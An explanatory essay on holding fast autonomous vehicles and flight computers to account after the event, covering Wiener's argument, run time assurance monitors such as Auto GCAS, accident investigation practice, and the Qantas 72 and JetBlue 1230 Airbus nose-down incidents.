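# Accountability after the event for fast autonomous systems: self-driving cars and aircraft control

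## Why fast systems are held to account after the event

Computers increasingly control the motion of aircraft and road vehicles directly. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, they convert inputs from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that make the aircraft pitch, roll and turn. In a car, software can steer, brake and accelerate. Many times a second, these computers read the sensors, estimate where the vehicle is and what surrounds it, and send a command to the controls. Nobody checks each command before the vehicle carries it out. When a command does harm, engineers, regulators and courts work out afterwards what happened, who should answer for it and what has to change.

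SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation in cars from level 0 (none) to level 5 (driving anywhere without a person). Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver must supervise. From level 3 upward, the car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all of the driving within set conditions without human supervision. A level 3 system may still ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. A level 4 system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. After a crash, the level determines whether anyone in the car was supposed to be watching the road.

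### The parts of accountability, and the time they take

*No One to Blame* (2026) quotes a widely used definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever has a claim to an answer, such as a court, a regulator or the public. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives a similar test, in which the forum must be able to request information, discuss it with the agent and sanction the agent. A flight computer fails that test because no one can usefully argue with it or fine it, so the actor has to be a person or an organisation behind the machine, usually the manufacturer or the operator.

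Both definitions concern past conduct. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) argues that accountability can support sanctions and blame, but that its broader purpose includes learning and better behaviour in future. That purpose matters more than usual for a machine with thousands of identical copies, because they all share any design fault. For fast autonomous systems, then, accountability means having to explain an action, bear its consequences and correct what caused it.

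Explaining an event, imposing consequences and correcting the fault all take time. An explanation requires data from the event and somebody able to interpret them. Deciding on consequences fairly requires at least the facts. To correct a fault, engineers must diagnose it, design a change, test that the change brings in no new fault, and install it across a fleet. Different parties may also do these things at different times. A manufacturer's engineers may explain a crash within weeks, a regulator may then order the repair, and an insurer may pay a year after the crash. Some of the work can start before a crash. A company can agree to pay for any crash its software causes and write down what the software should do, but it can explain what the software did only after the event.

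### A time budget at 40 miles per hour

A car at 40 mph covers 17.9 metres every second. If a person needs 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard, decide what to do and press the brake, the car travels about 27 metres before braking begins. A controller running at 10 cycles a second makes 15 decisions in that time.

Braking itself takes a distance of v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. A reasonable figure for hard braking on a dry road is 7 metres per second squared, which gives a distance of about 23 metres. If an obstacle is 40 metres ahead and the controller brakes after a single cycle, the car travels 1.8 metres before braking and stops after roughly 25 metres, with 15 to spare. If a person must approve the braking first, the brakes come on with only 13 metres left, and the approval step causes the car to hit the obstacle at about 26 mph. This calculation leaves out delays in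 the sensors and brakes, which would affect both cases.

Explaining the action to a person beforehand takes even longer. A twenty-word explanation takes five seconds to read at four words a second, and the car travels 89 metres in that time. A more diligent reviewer would not help, because an hour of driving at 10 cycles a second contains 36,000 decisions, which would take 15 hours to review at 1.5 seconds each.

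Requiring a person's approval works when waiting is safe. A driverless car that has stopped at a blocked road can wait for remote assistance, which is advice from a person elsewhere who does not steer the car. If a child runs into the street, waiting for approval is dangerous because the car keeps moving while the person thinks.

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft, with larger numbers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, an average of more than 900 feet per second. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, an automatic system took control, levelled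 the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average rate of descent, the aircraft would have fallen another 1,350 feet during a second and a half of deliberation.

### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejects the assumption that people can interfere with a machine at any time because they made it. Machines do a limited range of tasks far faster than people, so people may understand how a machine did a task only long after it has finished. They can still criticise the machine in theory, but their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Wiener gives the example of a car, which may already have hit a wall by the time the driver reacts to what they sense and tries to stop.

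Wiener also argues that people need feedback to act, so the power to stop a machine is of little use to them if they cannot tell that it needs stopping. He compares them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the muscles send back no sense of position. He also imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have ended six months earlier. The factory is slow compared with a flight computer, but the owner is ruined because it still runs faster than news of it reaches him.

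Both of his remedies apply before the event. He wants human understanding of machines to develop in step with their performance. Where an operation is too fast and irrevocable for people to interrupt, he wants them to be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire.

Accountability afterwards is a weaker remedy than either, and it depends on people being able to work out what the machine did. Wiener concedes that people may in principle be able to comprehend any machine they build, sooner or later, though he warns that "later" could mean years or generations. Accountability also depends on repetition, which his example of a single car leaves out. Criticism that comes too late for the people in the car that hit the wall can still help the next thousand cars with the same software, provided that the diagnosis is right and the repair arrives before the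 situation recurs. This reasoning fails for a disaster that must not happen even once. Wiener's own case was a learning machine in charge of nuclear war, where gathering enough experience to program it would probably have wiped out humanity first. Car and aircraft crashes are terrible on a smaller scale, and the survivors can learn from them.

### Limits set in advance

A good reply to Wiener is that another machine can review an action too fast for a person to review, and that engineers can restrict a controller before anyone switches it on. They can test it, limit what it may command, and fit an automatic monitor that overrides it in time.

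Testing alone is not enough to show that a system is safe. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's benchmark for an "extremely improbable" failure, a probability of one in a billion, which they relate to flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers must therefore argue for safety largely from the design. This is hard with neural networks, because their complexity often rules out rigorous guarantees.

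An authority limit is cruder but more dependable. In the simplest version, software replaces any command outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted value. This limits harmful commands, but it also weakens strong commands that are correct, so a car whose software may brake only gently will not stop in 23 metres.

Run time assurance leaves the main controller its full powers until danger is close. A simple monitor tracks the vehicle's state and switches control to a verified backup when it detects that the vehicle is about to become unsafe. One standard form, the Simplex architecture, pairs a high-performance controller that has not been fully verified with a simpler backup. The Boeing 777 is a precedent. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the simpler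 design's limits. Running two copies of the same software would protect less, because both would share its design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such faults are common in components that learn from data, and applies the Simplex approach to perception, the part of a self-driving system that works out what is around the vehicle.

A monitor has to act before the vehicle breaks a limit, and the mathematics is simple for a car heading towards a wall. Let d be the distance to the wall. The car can still stop only if

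v² ≤ 2ad.

Hobbs and colleagues define the constraint set as the states in which nothing has yet gone wrong, and the safe set as the smaller group of states from which the vehicle can stay out of trouble. At 40 mph, with the braking figure used above, the boundary of the safe set is 23 metres from the wall. A car 15 metres from the wall at that speed has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore keep checking the inequality and apply the brakes while the inequality still holds.

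The system that rescued the F-16 student, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), works on this principle. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The monitor takes the aircraft's position from its navigation equipment and looks up the surrounding terrain in an onboard database. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a standard recovery, which is a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot keeps control as long as that path clears the terrain by a set buffer, and the system gives a warning as the margin shrinks. If the pilot does nothing and the predicted path meets the buffered terrain, the autopilot flies the recovery, holds it until the aircraft is on a safe course, and gives control back. Under its requirements, the system must also record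 data about every activation.

The designers had to decide how late the system should intervene. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the aircraft would scrape the ground. With less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so an intervention does not count as a nuisance. A person who took 1.5 seconds to approve the manoeuvre would use up the entire margin.

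Preventing collisions is the lowest of the ground collision avoidance system's three priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to an open-source version, explains that a system that cannot verify its orientation sensors should switch itself off, because it might otherwise fly the aircraft into the ground. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable the system. The designers therefore accept some risk of failing to prevent a collision in order to keep false alarms very rare.

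In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. For this hazard, the reply to Wiener largely succeeds. But the ground is unusually easy to avoid, because it is mapped and does not move, and a powerful fighter can escape nearly all of it by climbing. Slower aircraft need a choice of at least three manoeuvres. A car in a city has no map of where pedestrians will be in two seconds, and no single manoeuvre is always safe, since even hard braking can cause a collision from behind.

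Even a successful rescue leaves questions that only a later inquiry can answer, and the most basic is whether the monitor acted at all. Major Luke O'Sullivan, the instructor in the Arizona incident, told Shapiro that he did not know at first whether the system had recovered the aircraft or the student had woken up. He and the student found out after landing, from the recording of the cockpit display. When another F-16 may have saved its pilot in Nevada in 2020, Asia Times reported an Air Force spokesman as saying that the review of the manoeuvre, which lasts a few seconds, could take up to three months.

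Investigators also have to ask why the aircraft came so close to the ground, which the monitor cannot determine, and whether the intervention was necessary. The monitor can itself be at fault, so although it reduces the number of accidents to explain, it is also another component that investigators may have to examine. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) is a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on bringing the technology to small civilian aircraft. It treats an activation that creates a risk of collision where there was none as a hazard in its own right. The study's 53 test flights exposed critical deficiencies in the experimental software.

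### Recorders

An inquiry after the event depends on what the machine recorded. Airliners carry a crash-protected flight data recorder, which stores the aircraft's recent measurements and control positions, and a second recorder for cockpit sounds. In cars, an event data recorder (EDR) stores only a few measurements, such as speed and braking, from the seconds around a crash, and whether a car must have one depends on the country. For automated cars, regulators have devised the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which logs when the automated system was switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over or made an emergency manoeuvre.

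An EDR can show how fast a car was going, and a DSSAD can show whether a person or the software was driving, but neither can show why the software failed to brake. To find out why, engineers need the camera, radar and other sensor data, which they can run through the same software or a changed version of it, a method called replay. Replay can show whether a proposed repair would have changed the outcome, but the data and the software usually belong to the company whose product crashed. Judging whether the outcome was acceptable is a separate task, and may require comparing it with a reference driver model, a mathematical description of how a competent human would have reacted.

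### Investigation without blame

The people who hold the evidence about an accident often have the most to lose from it. Aviation deals with this by investigating the causes of an accident separately from who is to blame. The rule is in *Annex 13* to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation. The current edition, published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 2024, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Courts and regulators may still pursue blame or liability, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so in separate proceedings.

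In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and *Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from that accident. The NTSB's regulations apply this ban to the Board's own report, which contains its analysis and its finding of probable cause, but let litigants use its investigators' factual reports. Lawyers still dispute what the ban covers. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in Washington State in which one side argued that factual information from an investigation was admissible. The court still struck out the report, along with parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

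The rule exists to give investigators access to evidence. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, argues that investigators can review crucial evidence and reach conclusions about the cause because they are independent and do not aim to assign blame. An engineer who expects every admission to be used in a damages suit has good reason to say little, and a manufacturer with the same expectation has good reason to respond through lawyers.

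The complaint against the arrangement is that it favours manufacturers. The NTSB relies on outside "parties", including manufacturers and airlines, for technical knowledge. AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, written by a lawyer for an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says that pilots and their families rarely become parties and seldom see the evidence until the investigation is over. Manufacturers get access to the investigation, and the NTSB routinely asks them for input on its final report. A manufacturer can then invoke the statute in court, as General Electric did after the 1989 airliner crash at Sioux City. In *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), the plaintiffs wanted the jury to see the NTSB's report, and General Electric and United Airlines moved to exclude it.

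The NTSB's safeguards, described in its *The Party System*, bar parties from assigning anyone in a legal or litigation role. Parties also take no part in the analysis or the writing of the report, though they may submit proposed findings. These rules cannot guarantee that a company hands over everything it has. Salon (1999) reported that Boeing took three years, and pressure from a Senate subcommittee chairman among others, to acknowledge and release a study relevant to the explosion of TWA Flight 800. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions. A lawyer for some of the families said that using manufacturers in this way was "like getting an arsonist to help determine the cause of the fire". However, *Safety in the Skies*, a study by the research organisation RAND (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), found that the arrangement works well in most circumstances,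 despite inherent conflicts of interest. That seems fair, since the NTSB could hardly examine a modern flight computer without its maker's help. But the quality of the explanation then depends partly on a company that may later have to pay for what the explanation reveals.

The NTSB, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, can recommend a change but cannot order one. The FAA has that power over aircraft and can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, change or stop flying a type of aircraft. For cars, the equivalent is a recall, a manufacturer's formal correction of a safety defect, which can be a software update. Years can pass between a recommendation and an order. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an investigation by student journalists, describes critical aviation safety improvements that stalled over costs and competing priorities.

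Shapiro writes that Auto GCAS was fully functional in the early 1990s, but that the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data that later proved unusable. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the figures and found that nobody had compared the number of accidents with the hours flown. When he did so, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all. Testing ended in 2010, and the Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two more F-16 pilots died by flying into the ground or the sea in the last two months of that year.

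## Two Airbus nose-down events: Qantas 72 in 2008 and JetBlue 1230 in 2025

Airliner manufacturers and regulators can act within weeks, sometimes before anyone has proved what went wrong, whereas the US Air Force took about two decades to fit its fighters with a collision avoidance system that already worked. In October 2008, the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pushed its nose down in cruise, injuring more than a hundred people. Airbus warned airlines a week later, but investigators worked on the accident until December 2011 and never found out what triggered it. In October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 also pitched down in cruise without a command from its pilots. Within a month, regulators ordered airlines to change computers on about 6,000 aircraft, although the cause is still in dispute.

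### How flight computers compare sensors

Flight computers use measurements of the angle of attack, the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. To prevent this, the computers on Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners lower the nose when the measured angle passes a limit, even if the pilot is trying to raise it. A false measurement can therefore make them push down the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally.

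Software that reads only one sensor cannot check that reading against another. The Boeing 737 MAX software involved in two later crashes had this weakness. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which reading is wrong. With three, it can use the median, or middle value. If the sensors read 2.2°, 2.3° and 50.6°, the median is 2.3°, while the average is 18.4°. If one sensor's reading stays far from the median for long enough, the software can treat that sensor as faulty and ignore it for the rest of the flight.

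The median fails when two sensors are wrong in the same way, because it is then one of the wrong values. Computers can fail too, so aircraft carry several. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB)'s final report on the Qantas accident, describes how the A330 does this. Three primary and two secondary computers can move the control surfaces, and the two types have different hardware and software. Inside each computer, a command channel calculates the movement, and a monitor channel repeats the calculation and compares the results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, so a programming mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other. But both teams worked from the same specification, so a mistake in it would appear in both channels.

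### The Qantas accident

Qantas flight 72 left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. About three hours later, while the aircraft was at 37,000 feet in fine weather, one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send out false values. These units process measurements of the surrounding air and the aircraft's motion and pass them to other systems. The false values came in brief spikes, and the air data between them was mostly correct. Within two seconds the autopilot disconnected, and the captain took manual control. Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, although the aircraft was not close to either condition.

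Two minutes after the spikes began, the nose dropped. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It reached 8.4° nose-down and lost 690 feet before it began to climb. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less sharply, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia. The ATSB counted at least 119 people injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

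The pilots could have prevented the first drop only by switching off the air data part of the faulty unit, and nothing in the cockpit indicated that they should. The unit's internal tests had marked its motion data as invalid but had missed the false air data, so the unit sent out the angle-of-attack spikes as valid readings.

### How two spikes got past the software

For most measurements, the A330's primary computers used the median of the values from the three data units. Angle of attack was an exception because one sensor is on the left side of the fuselage and the other two are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can give wrong readings, which would make the median wrong too. Airbus therefore had the software average the values from units 1 and 2, which come from opposite sides, and use unit 3 only as a check.

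A single bad value can distort an average, so the software needed extra rules. It read all three values 25 times a second. If the value from unit 1 or 2 was too far from the median of the three, the software used the last good value for 1.2 seconds instead of current readings. If the value stayed that far from the median for more than one second, the software rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight and averaged the values from the other two.

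After the 1.2 seconds, the software took the current average of units 1 and 2 as its new starting value. For that one reading, it did not compare the average with the median or apply its usual limit on how fast the value could change. It then returned to normal operation.

These rules handled nearly every fault. If a unit jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, the software rejected it after one second, before the hold ended. A single short spike was over by the time the software took a fresh reading. The rules failed only if one spike was too short to cause a rejection and another was present when the hold ended.

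The table shows such a case. The normal reading of 2.3° and the second spike of 50.6° are the values Airbus used to simulate the first drop. The size and length of the first spike, the start of the second spike and the readings from unit 3 are assumed for illustration.

| Time since first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | What the software does | Value it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averages units 1 and 2 | 2.3° |
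| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Finds unit 1 far from the median and starts the hold | 2.3° |
| 0.2 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Continues the hold, although the spike is over | 2.3° |
| 1.1 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Continues the hold, so the new spike has no effect yet | 2.3° |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Ends the hold and averages units 1 and 2 unchecked | About 26° |
| 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Brings the value down at a limited rate | Falling from about 26° |

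The median is 2.3° in every row. The timing also had to be exact. If the second spike had ended at 1.1 seconds, it would have had no effect, and if it had begun at 1.3 seconds, it would only have started another hold.

An angle of 26° would mean that the aircraft was about to stall, so the computers lowered the nose. The stall protection moved the elevators, the panels on the tail that control pitch, by 4°. A separate correction, which counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed, added another 6°. Both stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch. A larger error would have done less harm, because above 30° the software would have switched to a backup set of control rules that lacks the stall protection. With unit 2 reading 2.3°, unit 1 would have had to spike above 57.7° to trigger that switch.

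The monitor channel did detect a discrepancy, because the two channels read the sensors at slightly different moments and briefly calculated different elevator positions. The system therefore passed control of the elevators to another primary computer, which followed the same rule for angle of attack. When further spikes arrived with the wrong timing, that computer pushed the nose down again. The system then switched to the backup rules, which limited the second elevator movement to about 6°.

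Airbus had already set limits that prevented the fault from pushing the nose down near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waits two seconds before acting, and by then the software would have rejected any unit whose spike lasted that long. The other correction works only at high speed, with the wheels and flaps retracted. The ATSB concluded that the fault was very unlikely to have destroyed the aircraft at any stage of flight.

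### The hold was itself a repair

The first version of the A330's angle-of-attack software came from the older A320 and had no 1.2-second hold. In December 1991, during a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control design, the two sensors on the same side temporarily gave wrong readings, and the software rejected the correct reading from the other side. Airbus rewrote the rules to prevent this. It chose 1.2 seconds for the hold because it considered that the longest time the aircraft could safely rely on a remembered value while manoeuvring.

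Airbus's engineers tested the new version against the situation that had exposed a problem in the old one, and repeated earlier tests to check that the change had not broken anything else. The ATSB judged that they would not realistically have tested two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless somebody already suspected a problem. The data unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a way the unit could fail. Airbus and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both thought Airbus had probably not discussed the change with the certifying authority at the time.

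The ATSB believed engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in each mode of the software, especially in the transitions between modes. That would be a huge task for a complete flight control system but is more reasonable for a small change to one rule. Engineers can also do this check without knowing how a sensor might fail.

By the certification standard, the design was safe enough. The European guidance classed an event that could seriously injure or kill a small proportion of those on board as "hazardous", and required its probability to be no higher than about one in ten million per flight hour. The A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours with one such event, a rate of

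1 / 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or about one in 28 million. Airbus had set itself a stricter target of less than one in a billion, and the observed rate was roughly 36 times that, although a single event is a poor basis for estimating a rate. The Qantas accident was therefore compatible with the rules, and Airbus and the regulators still treated it as something to correct.

### What the investigation established by 2011

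The flight data recorder showed that the elevators had moved without matching pilot input, and that angle-of-attack values of 50.6° had appeared around the time of both drops. The recorder had not stored every reading the computers used, so Airbus reconstructed the missing ones in an engineering simulator, much as engineers use replay to study a car crash. To reproduce the first drop, its engineers fed in two spikes and varied how long the second continued after the hold ended. When it continued for about 0.4 seconds, the simulated elevators moved as the real ones had. The second drop was harder to reproduce and required at least four spikes and two holds.

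Investigators took longer to explain the false data. The ATSB (2009) published a second interim report that November. According to CAPA's *ATSB releases second report into Qantas A330-303 in-flight upset* (2009), the ATSB had still not found the cause of the data unit's behaviour, although Airbus was already modifying the flight control software. The ATSB expected at the time to finish in the second quarter of 2010, but it released its final report on 19 December 2011, more than three years after the accident.

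By then the investigators had traced the problem to the data unit's processor. It had sometimes combined the value of one measurement with the label of another, so a flight computer could receive another quantity labelled as an angle of attack. They had also found two other cases, one in the same unit on the same aircraft in September 2006 and one in a different unit on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. Units of that model had logged more than 128 million hours in service.

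The ATSB never established what made the processor mix up its labels. It found a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference all unlikely. Many people suspected a naval communication station near Learmonth, because all three cases had happened off Western Australia, but the station's signals at those places were far below the level the unit could tolerate. The remaining candidate was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip. The investigators could not arrange to test the affected units at a suitable radiation facility, and the ATSB concluded that it had too little evidence to say whether a particle was involved. Asianet Newsable reports that the radiation expert Clive Dyer has long considered it the likely trigger. The ATSB was right to be more cautious, because its list of possible causes may have been incomplete,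 and ruling out the others would not then prove that a particle was responsible.

### Remedies in stages

Airbus alerted airlines to the problem on 14 October 2008, a week after the accident and before this explanation was available. The next day it issued a procedure for pilots to switch off both parts of the affected data unit if a particular fault message appeared. EASA made the procedure compulsory from 19 November.

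The procedure had its first real test on 27 December, when a data unit failed in the same way. The crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. This stopped the unit from sending false angles of attack, but it does not prove that the procedure prevented an accident, because in 2006 the fault had lasted half an hour without affecting the flight path. The crew also found that the procedure failed to shut down the other half of the unit, and Airbus issued a corrected version on 4 January 2009.

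The permanent fix removed the hold. The new software still averages units 1 and 2, but adds checks on whether the three values agree. It also monitors each value for repeated jumps, and rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if it finds them. Qantas had an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009. During 2011, EASA certified the final software for all but one of the A330 and A340 models. Airbus also reviewed how the computers handled the data units' other measurements, and changed the rules for several.

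Northrop Grumman, which made the data unit, had a harder task because it did not know what caused the fault. It first tried adding checks on the labels, but in testing these interfered with the unit's most frequent tasks. It then made an existing self-test more sensitive, so the unit would stop transmitting sooner if its output failed. Qantas and its subsidiary Jetstar began recording more of the data from unit 1 on their A330s, which would give investigators better evidence if the fault returned.

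Engineers might have found the problem from the 2006 case before anyone was hurt. Technicians had restarted the unit, tested it, found nothing wrong and returned the aircraft to service. The ATSB considered this reasonable, since single faults in systems with backups are common and usually harmless. But it criticised the industry's practice of keeping a detailed history only for units removed from an aircraft. This practice makes it easy to lose track of an intermittent fault that disappears when the unit is restarted.

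*QANTAS Airbus A330-303, VH-QPA 7 October 2008*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, cites a press report that about 150 passengers received millions of dollars in a settlement with Airbus and Northrop Grumman.

### The JetBlue incident

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was flying from Cancún, Mexico, to Newark, New Jersey, at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), the drop lasted about four to five seconds before the autopilot, which was still engaged, corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa, Florida. Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), which reproduces the NTSB's preliminary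 report, lists 22 minor injuries, to 18 passengers and four flight attendants.

The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes a JetBlue report to the FAA that lists a fault message about pitch control in ELAC 2. In a first diagnosis, JetBlue's technical staff quickly identified that computer as the source, using the flight recorder data. Technicians replaced it, and the aircraft passed its tests. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported on 5 November that the aircraft was back in service.

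Replacing the computer was enough to return one aircraft to service, but if the fault was in the software, thousands of other aircraft had it too. Thales, which makes the ELACs, examined those from the JetBlue aircraft at its site in Châtellerault, France, with NTSB investigators present. Airbus meanwhile reviewed the design of the whole flight control system and identified the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor.

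On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus sent an alert to operators. EASA and the FAA both issued emergency airworthiness directives the same day, and the FAA (2026) stated in the *Federal Register* that EASA's directive had prompted its own. EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025) covers one model of the computer, the ELAC B, running software version L104. Airlines had to replace these computers with ones running the earlier version, L103+, or modify them to run it. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

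ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) put the number of affected aircraft at around 6,000. Airlines had to make the change before an aircraft's next flight after 29 November, apart from up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where technicians could do the work. On many aircraft the remedy was to undo a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Some older aircraft needed new hardware. There was disruption, but FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* found that US carriers escaped the worst of it.

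The suspect software apparently came with a safety improvement. Airbus's *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), the alert of 28 November, lists modifications that installed L104 in support of "Safety Beyond Standard". If Airbus's diagnosis is right, the A320 update, like the A330's 1.2-second hold, was meant to make the aircraft safer but introduced a new weakness.

### Solar radiation, cosmic rays or a switchover

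In a public statement quoted in part by AirInsight (2025), Airbus attributed the problem to "intense solar radiation", which could corrupt data that the flight controls need. Airbus was describing a bit flip, in which a high-energy particle hits a chip and changes a stored binary digit, or bit, from 0 to 1 or the reverse. For example, if the leftmost bit of the eight-bit number 00000101 (5) flips, the number becomes 10000101 (133). The chip is usually undamaged, and the error disappears when the software next writes to the same place, so the computer can later pass every test on the ground.

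Software can stop a number corrupted by a particle strike from reaching the elevators. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences. Many aircraft computers have memory that corrects its own errors, although this does not protect numbers inside the processor. Several channels can make the same calculation and outvote one that has gone wrong. Software can also keep copies of important values. Daniels worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which stored each critical value three times, with every bit reversed in one of the copies. If one copy's value changed from 5 to 133, the software could use the other two to restore it. The software also kept a permanent count of such errors, which an investigator would want after an unexplained movement.

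Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its software had too few defences of this kind. He says this is a guess, because Airbus has not published the details.

The solar part of Airbus's explanation was soon disputed. The alert to operators, as quoted by AeroMorning, referred to "exposure to solar flares". Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* checked satellite measurements of solar protons, the relevant particles, and found no event that would account for the incident. This is a good objection to Airbus's wording but a weaker one to the bit flip itself, because cosmic rays constantly reach the Earth from outside the solar system and produce showers of other particles, including neutrons, when they hit the atmosphere. Jones (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, calls cosmic rays an established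 cause of bit flips in memory and, less often, in processors. The Belgian space-weather centre, in SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, still considers a high-energy particle the most likely trigger.

A solar storm on 30 October would have supported Airbus's explanation by giving an independent reason to suspect radiation on that day in particular, but the Sun was quiet. Ordinary cosmic rays are present on every flight, so their presence is weak evidence that radiation caused this incident. Daniels is also surprised that the software led to an incident so soon after its release. He infers that bit flips are fairly common and that most aircraft software copes with them.

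The BEA seems to give a different explanation in its notice. It states that the movement "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", meaning that control was passing from one ELAC to the other. The BEA describes the notice's contents as preliminary data from the American authorities, so the notice passes on their early information and is not a separate French analysis.

A bit flip and a switchover could also both have happened. A particle could have caused a fault in ELAC 2, and the nose could have dropped while the other computer took over. JetBlue's fault message fits that sequence, but it fits a switchover with another cause equally well. To tell which happened, investigators would need to know what was in the computers' memory at the time, or to reproduce the movement in a laboratory with and without a bit flip, and nobody has published either kind of evidence.

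A claim against JetBlue would be easier to win if the cause was a known fault than if it was a random particle strike that nobody could have foreseen. By early February 2026, three passengers had sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales in federal court in Tampa. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their allegation that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot fault during ELAC switchovers across its fleet. The passengers' lawyers point out that the French notice mentions a switchover and not solar radiation. The plaintiffs make the allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand.

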